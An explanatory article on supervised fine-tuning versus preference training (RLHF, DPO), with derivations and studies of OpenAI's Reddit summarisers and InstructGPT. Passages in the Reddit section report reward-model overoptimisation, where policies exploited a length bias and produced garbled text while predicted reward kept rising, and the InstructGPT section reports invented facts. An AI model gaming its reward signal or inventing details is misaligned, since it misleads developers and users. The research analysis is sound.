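# Why language models need preference training after supervised fine-tuning

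## Supervised fine-tuning, preference data and the second stage

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network that developers train on vast collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given a question, a base model continues the text, often without answering. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

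Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning generally follows, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better and the developers train the model on those judgements. OpenAI researchers first demonstrated this second stage at large scale in 2020, on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to InstructGPT, a general assistant and the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most developers have since kept some version of this sequence. It is not obvious that they need the second stage, because a model ought to be able to learn everything about a good answer from a good enough set of examples.

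### One prompt, one demonstration, one pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

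A demonstration for the same prompt would contain a single answer, such as "Yes, Cyril Ramaphosa." The model can learn a name, a length and a tone from this, but not whether a longer answer would have been as good, or that the surname matters far more than the "Yes". Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning author, makes the general point that a demonstration does not identify which of its features distinguish it from another acceptable answer.

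The pair adds an answer to steer away from, but otherwise it provides less information than a supervised example. The label shows only that GPT-4's answer was preferred to "Jacob Zuma", not that it was good or why it was preferred. The chosen answer is correct, but it is also longer and more hedged, so a model could fit the label just by learning to write more and hedge. Raschka therefore recommends pairs that differ in the one quality the developer cares about, with a rejected answer plausible enough to make the choice informative.

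### What copying optimises

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the demonstrated answer, made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

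where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the answer that come before the $t$-th. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the demonstrations. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the pressure is greatest where the model finds the example most surprising. As Lambert notes, this is the loss from pretraining, unchanged. Developers merely mask the prompt, so that the model does not spend effort on predicting users' questions.

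To see where this training leads, one needs the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the demonstrations come. Then

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

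where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}$ is an average over answers drawn from the data. The first term does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss. Lowering the loss and lowering the divergence are therefore the same thing, and the divergence reaches zero only when the model's distribution equals that of the examples. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the same derivation for pretraining. Researchers call this direction the forward KL: the average runs over the data, and the model generates nothing.

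Suppose nine in ten demonstrations for the South African prompt name Ramaphosa and one in ten names Zuma. If the model gives Ramaphosa the probability $q$, its average loss is $-0.9 \log q - 0.1 \log (1-q)$, which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.9$. Even a perfectly trained model therefore gets the name wrong one time in ten, and more training on such demonstrations will not help. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem with a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know of the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers.

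If a developer filters the demonstrations so that only good answers remain, matching their distribution is the right goal for SFT. Always picking the most likely answer at the time of use would also fix the problem in the example above, but not when most of the answers are bad. The argument shows only that SFT reproduces the quality of its examples and doesn't itself include a way to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

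### Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison offers no distribution to copy, so preference tuning needs a link between "A beat B" and something that a developer can optimise. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

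$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Under this model, annotators sometimes choose the worse answer, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

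Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. A reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt. Using a single scale is also a substantive assumption, because it rules out a stable preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In its basic form, the formula also treats all annotators as having the same preferences, which they clearly do not.

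To estimate the rewards, developers train a reward model. They take a language model, often the SFT model itself, and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

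This loss is the negative log-probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.31 when the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 1, 0.69 when the two answers tie, and 1.31 when the model ranks them wrongly by the same margin. Lambert writes that developers commonly train on the pairs only once to avoid overfitting. The trained reward model can score answers no annotator has seen, including those the policy will produce later in its training.

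### The RLHF objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

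Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means the answers come from the policy itself. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage, normally the SFT model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximise reward would give the same top-scoring answer to a prompt every time. Because answers consist of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters, so they use a reinforcement learning algorithm. Early systems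 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in deliberately limited steps.

The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by reward. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other; with $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. SFT has no comparable dial, since its optimum keeps the proportions of the examples whatever they are.

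Lambert shows algebraically that maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. The order of the two distributions matters when the policy cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target splits nearly all its probability between a short good answer and a long good one, and the policy can either spread its probability evenly over both answers and muddled blends of them, or commit to the short answer.

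| | Short answer | Long answer | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Spread policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Committed policy | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |

Forward KL penalises leaving out the long answer so heavily that it favours the spread policy, even though a third of that policy's answers are muddled. Reverse KL favours the committed policy. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

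It is somewhat uncertain how much the direction of the KL explains any advantage RLHF has over SFT. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the various methods would all arrive at the same policy given full coverage of possible answers and unlimited computation. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) likewise derives a shared optimum for RLHF and for SFT on the chosen answers. On this view, the direction of the KL matters because data and computation are limited. Ordinary SFT on demonstrations also has a different target from RLHF. SFT targets the distribution of the examples, while RLHF targets the reference model reweighted by reward. An advantage for RLHF could therefore come from either its target or the direction of the KL.

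### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can read the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and Bradley-Terry uses nothing but such differences. Substituting into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

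$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The only new symbol is $h_\theta(y)$, the policy's log-probability for an answer minus the reference model's. Multiplied by $\beta$, it serves as the reward, so developers need neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated during training. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores every pair as a tie. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. An SFT update on the chosen answer only raises that answer's probability.

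The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h_\theta$, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the likelihood of the rejected answer drops faster. Some developers add an SFT term on the chosen answer to keep its likelihood from falling, a remedy Lambert describes among the tools for controlling optimisation.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

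SFT comes before preference training for practical reasons. These formulas don't require that order mathematically, as Raschka says explicitly. Given the France prompt, a base model might produce two lists of further questions, and it would learn very little from an annotator picking the less useless one. After SFT, the model knows the format and gives plausible answers, so annotators can judge finer differences between them. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had been through SFT but no further training.

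The need for a reference model is another reason to run SFT first. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ should be a model worth staying close to. PPO can also reinforce only what the policy produces, so a good answer that appears once in a billion samples will in practice never reach the reward model. Where no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by training on the chosen answers before they run DPO. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the usual justification for this order as training stability and better overall performance, though this does little to explain why the order helps.

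*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains on the chosen and rejected answers equally in its SFT step, to keep annotators' preferences secret. Such a step can teach the model the subject matter and the expected format, but not which answers annotators preferred. Other methods reduce the dependence on SFT. SimPO does without the reference model, and ORPO adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss, so the model learns to copy and compare answers in one run. According to *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), DPO needs an SFT model to start from, while ORPO seems to depend on one less.

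### Four meanings of the claim

People who say language models need a second stage may mean that comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, or that comparisons cost less to collect because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. This is a claim about data, and someone who accepts it could still train by imitation, running SFT on the chosen answer from each pair.

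The claim can also be about the objective, that training must make some answers less likely, or aim at what people value instead of matching the proportions in a dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues have this in mind when they contrast SFT, which replicates behaviour that people like, with RLHF, which tries to recover the aim behind the behaviour. Or the claim may be about whose answers the model trains on. A model trained only on other people's answers gets no correction for its own mistakes, and on-policy data, sampled from the model during its own training, would supply that correction. Finally, the claim may be that preference tuning has to be a separate step after SFT.

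Tajwar and colleagues sort the common methods by whether they lower the probability of some answers and whether they sample from the policy. Adding plain SFT and a column for the data to their scheme shows that a method can have one of these properties without the others.

| Method | Uses preference judgements | Pushes some answers down | Trains on the policy's fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | no | no | no |
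| SFT on chosen answers only | yes | no | no |
| Repeated sampling, then SFT on the best-scoring answers | yes | no | yes |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | yes | yes | no |
| PPO with a reward model | yes | yes | yes |

Timing is independent of all three columns, and SFT followed by preference training is one arrangement among several. ORPO uses preference pairs and makes rejected answers less likely without a separate step. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT again on filtered answers from the model that reinforcement learning produced, then more reinforcement learning.

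An experiment in which PPO beats SFT on demonstrations changes the data, the objective and the source of the answers at once, so it cannot by itself show which change caused the improvement. The cases support the four claims to different degrees, and a result that shows comparisons are useful may leave open whether reinforcement learning, or a second step, is needed.

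## Reddit summaries, 2020: preference training beats copying human summaries

Reddit users often end a long post with a summary of a sentence or two, labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). These summaries are free demonstrations for researchers, available in the millions but very uneven in quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used them to compare two ways of training a summariser. Some models only learned to copy the posters' summaries. Others started from a copying model and were trained further to score well on a reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons of summaries. Annotators much preferred the summaries from the models with this further training, even when the copying model was about ten times larger.

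### Why a likely summary can be a poor one

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why training a model to make human summaries more likely differs from training it to write good ones. The first is that likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing one synonym over another.

The SFT update shows why. At each position in the summary, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$ and converts these scores into probabilities $\pi_\theta(v)$. If the human summary has the token $y_t$ at that position, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

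$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the human's token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes down each of the other tokens by an amount that depends only on how probable the model thought it was. Nothing in the formula reflects whether the token was a near-synonym or a falsehood.

Suppose a poster is nervous about a trip to the beach. People summarizing the post write "nervous", "anxious", "scared" and "worried" equally often, and everyone who names the place writes "beach". One model gives "nervous" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three words 0.1, so its average loss at that word is 0.43 above the minimum possible. Another model matches the four words perfectly but writes "lake" instead of "beach" one time in ten, which puts its average loss at the place name only 0.11 above the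 minimum. The harmless preference for "nervous" adds about four times as much loss as the invented location, though a reader would surely consider the invented location worse.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both penalties would fall to zero, and the model would stop mentioning the lake because no human summary mentions it. The argument therefore applies to models that can't fit everything, where training on likelihood directs much of what the model can learn towards the phrasing habits of Reddit users. Comparisons also aren't the only possible remedy. Annotators could mark the word "lake" as wrong, and training could lower its probability directly. A judgement between two whole summaries is less specific, since the reward model has to learn from many pairs which words made the difference.

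Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, so that the wrong person had done whatever the post described. The two versions contained nearly the same words, but the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The second reason is that some demonstrations are poor. SFT copies the proportions of its data, so if some posters wrote careless summaries, the model has to give such summaries some probability. This limits how well copying can do. If a model reproduced the posters' distribution exactly, an annotator comparing its summaries with the posters' own would choose the model's half the time on average, and a larger model could only get closer to that rate.

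A model trained to imitate human summaries can sometimes write better ones. A developer can make it favour its most probable words instead of sampling words in proportion to their probability, which removes many one-off mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that T5, a Google model trained on human-written highlights of news articles, wrote better summaries than those highlights when sampled this way, although it copied heavily from the articles.

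Their remaining reason is that the model was trained only to continue text written by humans, but when it generates a summary, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

### The design

The original collection held about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that differences in length would not obscure differences in quality. This left 123,169 posts, of which they set aside about 5% for testing. Their main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same general design as GPT-3. They trained the supervised baselines by applying SFT to these models on the posters' summaries.

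For the preference data, annotators read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The criterion was how faithfully a summary would convey the post to someone who read only the summary. The paper reports a public release of 64,832 such comparisons. (The training split of the public preference data, as later researchers have used it, has 92,858.)

In an earlier project, annotators had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the models had learned to write summaries like those. This time, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Staff trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and held video calls with them. On one set of comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers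 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The annotators had evidently learned the researchers' standard, though even careful people often disagree about which of two short summaries of a post is better.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons, then ran PPO against it for a million generated summaries. PPO needs no human summary to imitate, so they could train on 287,790 posts, including many whose own summaries they had thrown out as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable. This is an advantage of the method, but it also means the feedback models were trained on more posts than the supervised models were.

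### What the annotators preferred

The paper illustrates the difference with a post by a 20-year-old man who has a date at the beach the next day. He has had a girlfriend for three years, but this is his first actual date. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do.

The poster's own summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship and calls him terrified. This could suggest that he is dating again after a break-up, which the post does not quite say. The 6.7B supervised model wrote that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days ago and wanted to know what to bring and do. This is correct but omits that it is his first date ever, which is why he is asking. The 6.7B feedback model included the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips,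 but it left out how the two had met and added an unnecessary "Thanks!"

Neither model made anything up here, so the example is stronger evidence for the broad claim that likelihood fails to capture quality than for the specific claim about false facts. The gain is in coverage, which is how much of the important content the summary keeps. When annotators rated accuracy, coherence and coverage separately, the feedback models also improved most on coverage.

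On the test posts, annotators preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model with about 12 billion parameters 43% of the time. The two models were each compared with the posters, not with each other, but the gap is large. The 43% is also close to the rate the ceiling argument implies for a large, competent copier, which is a little under half.

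Annotators also gave each summary an overall score out of seven. The 6.7B feedback model received a seven for 45% of its summaries. The supervised model of the same size received one for 20%, again slightly below the posters it was trained to copy, who received one for 23%. These scores are from 2020, so they are now useful for comparing training methods rather than for judging how well models can summarize.

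Stiennon and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The pretraining data had included news, but all the human judgements concerned Reddit. The 6.7B feedback model did almost as well as a 6.7B model fine-tuned on the news highlights themselves, with summaries about half as long. After an adjustment for length, annotators' ratings of its summaries were higher than those of the human-written highlights. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general, not just about summaries of Reddit posts. But the highlights were easy to beat, because annotators also preferred the first three sentences of an article to them.

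### Length, weak opponents and familiar judges

The annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the feedback models drifted to the maximum length the task allowed. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so length alone may explain some of the preference.

To separate the two, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two summarisers and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. For summaries of equal length, the estimated preference for the 6.7B feedback model over the posters fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at that size, but the feedback model stayed ahead of the supervised one at every length they examined.

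However, the reward model overvalued length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. The policy trained on the reward model's scores, so it learned this bias along with the useful part of the signal.

A more important limit on the headline result is that the human summaries came from Reddit posters, not professional summarisers. The posters were adding a line for other Reddit users, who could see the full post above it. OpenAI concedes that these summaries are "not the highest possible quality" and that its models had probably not reached human level. Beating them 61% or 70% of the time is a much weaker result than beating a careful writer who has been told exactly what the annotators want.

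The evaluators seem to have come from the same pool of contractors whose comparisons trained the reward model, and they used the same definition of quality. One would therefore expect them to prefer summaries from a model trained on that pool's preferences to those from a model fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries. That is partly the method's purpose, but it leaves open whether other readers would have the same preference.

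Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues partly checked the original result in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available models, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. GPT-3.5 had supplied none of the training comparisons, and it preferred their best 6.9B model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters nearly 80% of the time. This makes it hard to attribute the original result to one group of contractors, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a language model has its own biases as a judge, very possibly including one for length.

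In one example from the paper, a 22-year-old who has been with his girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend. The 1B supervised model's summary mentions the friend but not the girlfriend, so it omits the poster's dilemma. The PPO model's summary includes both. A 6.9B reward model scored the supervised summary at −3.4, the poster's own summary at −1.7 and the PPO summary at 2.9. The poster's summary, the kind of text the supervised model was trained to imitate, therefore scored much closer to the supervised summary than to the PPO summary.

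Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1B model also failed. They achieved higher values of the RLHF objective, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run whole sentences together without spaces. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with about 77% for the 6.9B reward model.

OpenAI had deliberately produced the same kind of failure by weakening the KL penalty in steps and asking annotators to judge the results. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. For a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the over-trained policy wrote a garbled complaint about a man who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and ended with swearing. Preference training lets a model do better than its demonstrations, but only up to the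 point where the reward model's scores stop tracking what people like.

The reward model scored the summaries that annotators liked best at about the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries. If its scores are accurate, roughly one in a hundred of the posters' summaries was already that good. A developer could in principle use the reward model to select those summaries and run SFT on them, without reinforcement learning.

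### The missing baseline

The supervised models learned from summaries that OpenAI didn't pay anyone to write. The feedback models learned from those same summaries and from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised human judgement. A fair comparison of the two methods would have required paying annotators to spend a similar number of hours writing excellent summaries, then running supervised fine-tuning on those.

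Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the cost of their data collection kept them from gathering an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, and in an appendix they call such a baseline prohibitively expensive. The reinforcement learning also required substantial compute, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model.

Without that baseline, the experiment cannot show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. It also cannot show that SFT was the obstacle, since the supervised models may have been weak largely because the Reddit summaries were weak. Finally, it cannot separate the effects of the data, the objective and the source of the answers, which later researchers have tried to do with more controlled comparisons on the same posts.

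The experiment does show, more narrowly, that given a large stock of mediocre demonstrations, which a developer can usually get for free, comparisons and practice improved the summaries far more than a tenfold increase in model size did. More parameters made the model better at copying the posters, but that did little to improve the summaries.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to the missing test in *Balancing the Budget*. They varied the split between demonstrations and preference pairs while holding the total number of training examples fixed, at sizes from 100 to 20,000. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks, including summarizing Reddit posts, and used DPO instead of PPO for preference training. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, the best mixtures had a growing share of preference pairs but still included some demonstrations.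 On the Reddit task, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

The ceiling argument predicts that pattern, since a model soon learns how posters write and gains little from thousands more summaries of the same kind. But the demonstrations in this study were again the posters' own summaries. Raghavendra and colleagues equalised the number of examples, and in a further analysis varied their assumed cost, but did not improve the quality of the summaries to be copied. GPT-4o judged the results under instructions that favoured summaries of no more than two or three sentences, so length is a less likely explanation than it was in 2020. None of the three studies tested whether SFT on several thousand expert summaries would have matched the feedback models.

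## InstructGPT, 2022: the second stage on a general assistant

Stiennon and colleagues could tell their annotators what made a good summary, but a general assistant has no such definition because users may ask for rap lyrics, a Spanish translation or an explanation of some code. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method from the Reddit study to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, using requests that customers had typed into the company's online service. OpenAI also paid for the demonstrations, so the supervised baseline no longer depended on what Reddit users had written. Annotators preferred the model with the second stage to the supervised model about 73% of the time. But the second-stage model also invented facts more often than the supervised model, and it was trained on far more human data.

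### Demonstrations, rankings and unlabelled prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They wrote the 12,725 demonstrations used for SFT and ranked models' answers to 33,207 prompts. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings, then ran PPO on another 31,144 prompts with no human labels.

For each prompt in the ranking set, an annotator ranked four to nine answers. Ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The whole set therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

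A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs. Each answer appears in eight of them, so they contain much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts would. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same update solved the problem. It also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

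Later models have only partly kept this order of stages. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers instead ran DPO after training on a teacher model and went back to SFT after reinforcement learning.

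### What annotators preferred

The best-known result is that annotators preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This compares a model trained in both stages with one trained in neither, and plain GPT-3 was a weak baseline. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. SFT alone would probably have fixed that. Adding a few examples of good behaviour to GPT-3's prompt was enough to reduce InstructGPT's win rate to 71%.

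The comparison with the SFT model tests the second stage. At 175B, annotators preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points), which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of every size with the 175B SFT model. They plotted the results for the 1.3B and 6B models without printing the numbers, but PPO did better than SFT at all three sizes. Like the Reddit scores, these results are now useful only for comparing training methods.

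The annotators sometimes rewarded answers that were no better. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The annotators may then have favoured hedged answers, which would have trained the reward model to favour them too.

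### Loss and human ratings

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations. After the first epoch, the models' loss on demonstrations held back from training got worse, which is a sign of overfitting and normally a reason to stop. Ouyang and colleagues continued because the reward model's scores and the annotators' ratings both kept improving.

The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why validation loss rose while human ratings improved, but the form of the SFT loss suggests a possible reason. Suppose that a request has four equally good opening words, and that annotators use each of them a quarter of the time. After one pass through the training data, the model gives each good opening a probability of 0.2 and bad openings a total of 0.2. Its average loss at that word is 1.61. After many passes, it gives one good opening 0.85, the other three 0.04 each and the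 bad ones a total of 0.03. The average loss rises to 2.45, although the model now starts badly only 3% of the time instead of 20%. The loss rises because the model gives three good openings little probability, which a user who reads a single answer won't notice.

The Reddit study's case against likelihood as a measure of quality rested largely on reasoning about what the loss can distinguish. In the InstructGPT study, validation loss actually got worse while quality improved as the same models trained.

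Annotators judged the answers better after fifteen more passes of imitation, so the finding is not evidence that imitation had reached its limit. It shows that a developer who relied on validation loss would have stopped training too early and blamed SFT for the result. Some of the mismatch between the loss and the annotators' judgments may also come from the prompts. Contractors wrote 1,550 of the 1,653 prompts in the SFT validation set, while the main human evaluations used prompts from customers.

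Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The SFT baseline therefore benefited a little from the comparison data, which makes it harder to attribute the 73% win rate against it to poor tuning.

### Invented facts

For tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, such as summarising an article, annotators recorded whether the answer contained made-up information. OpenAI reports the rates for all model sizes combined: 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT models and 17% for InstructGPT. The second stage therefore roughly doubled the rate, though the paper emphasises that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3.

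One possible reason is that the demonstrations were short. The median length was 18 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 39 tokens for prompts from customers. A model that imitates such short answers has little room to make anything up.

One of the paper's examples is a request to turn a recipe into a shopping list. The recipe gives hardly any quantities, and the annotator's demonstration just names the ingredients. InstructGPT invented quantities for its list (eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter of a cup of ketchup) and began it with a baking temperature that isn't in the recipe. Many people would still find this list more useful than the annotator's, and might prefer it in a comparison.

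The instructions to annotators may also have contributed. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. PPO was therefore optimising for a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the results. Ouyang and colleagues did not test either explanation. SFT can also teach a model to make things up when the demonstrations contain facts the model doesn't know, but in these tasks the prompt supplied the facts.

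The second stage helped on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175B GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time. SFT raised this only to 27%, while InstructGPT reached 69%.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With this instruction, 85% of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative, so the model was mostly avoiding the questions. InstructGPT's answers were true less often, at 61%, but 32% were both true and informative. A tendency to give fuller answers would explain why InstructGPT did better on TruthfulQA's combined measure and worse when the task was to stay within a given text.

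On other measures, most of the improvement came from SFT. Annotators judged 81% of GPT-3's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88% for SFT and 90% for InstructGPT. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the automatic toxicity score was 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 for SFT and 0.196 for InstructGPT.

### Losses on public benchmarks

PPO also made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had handled well. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people want. The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

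| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
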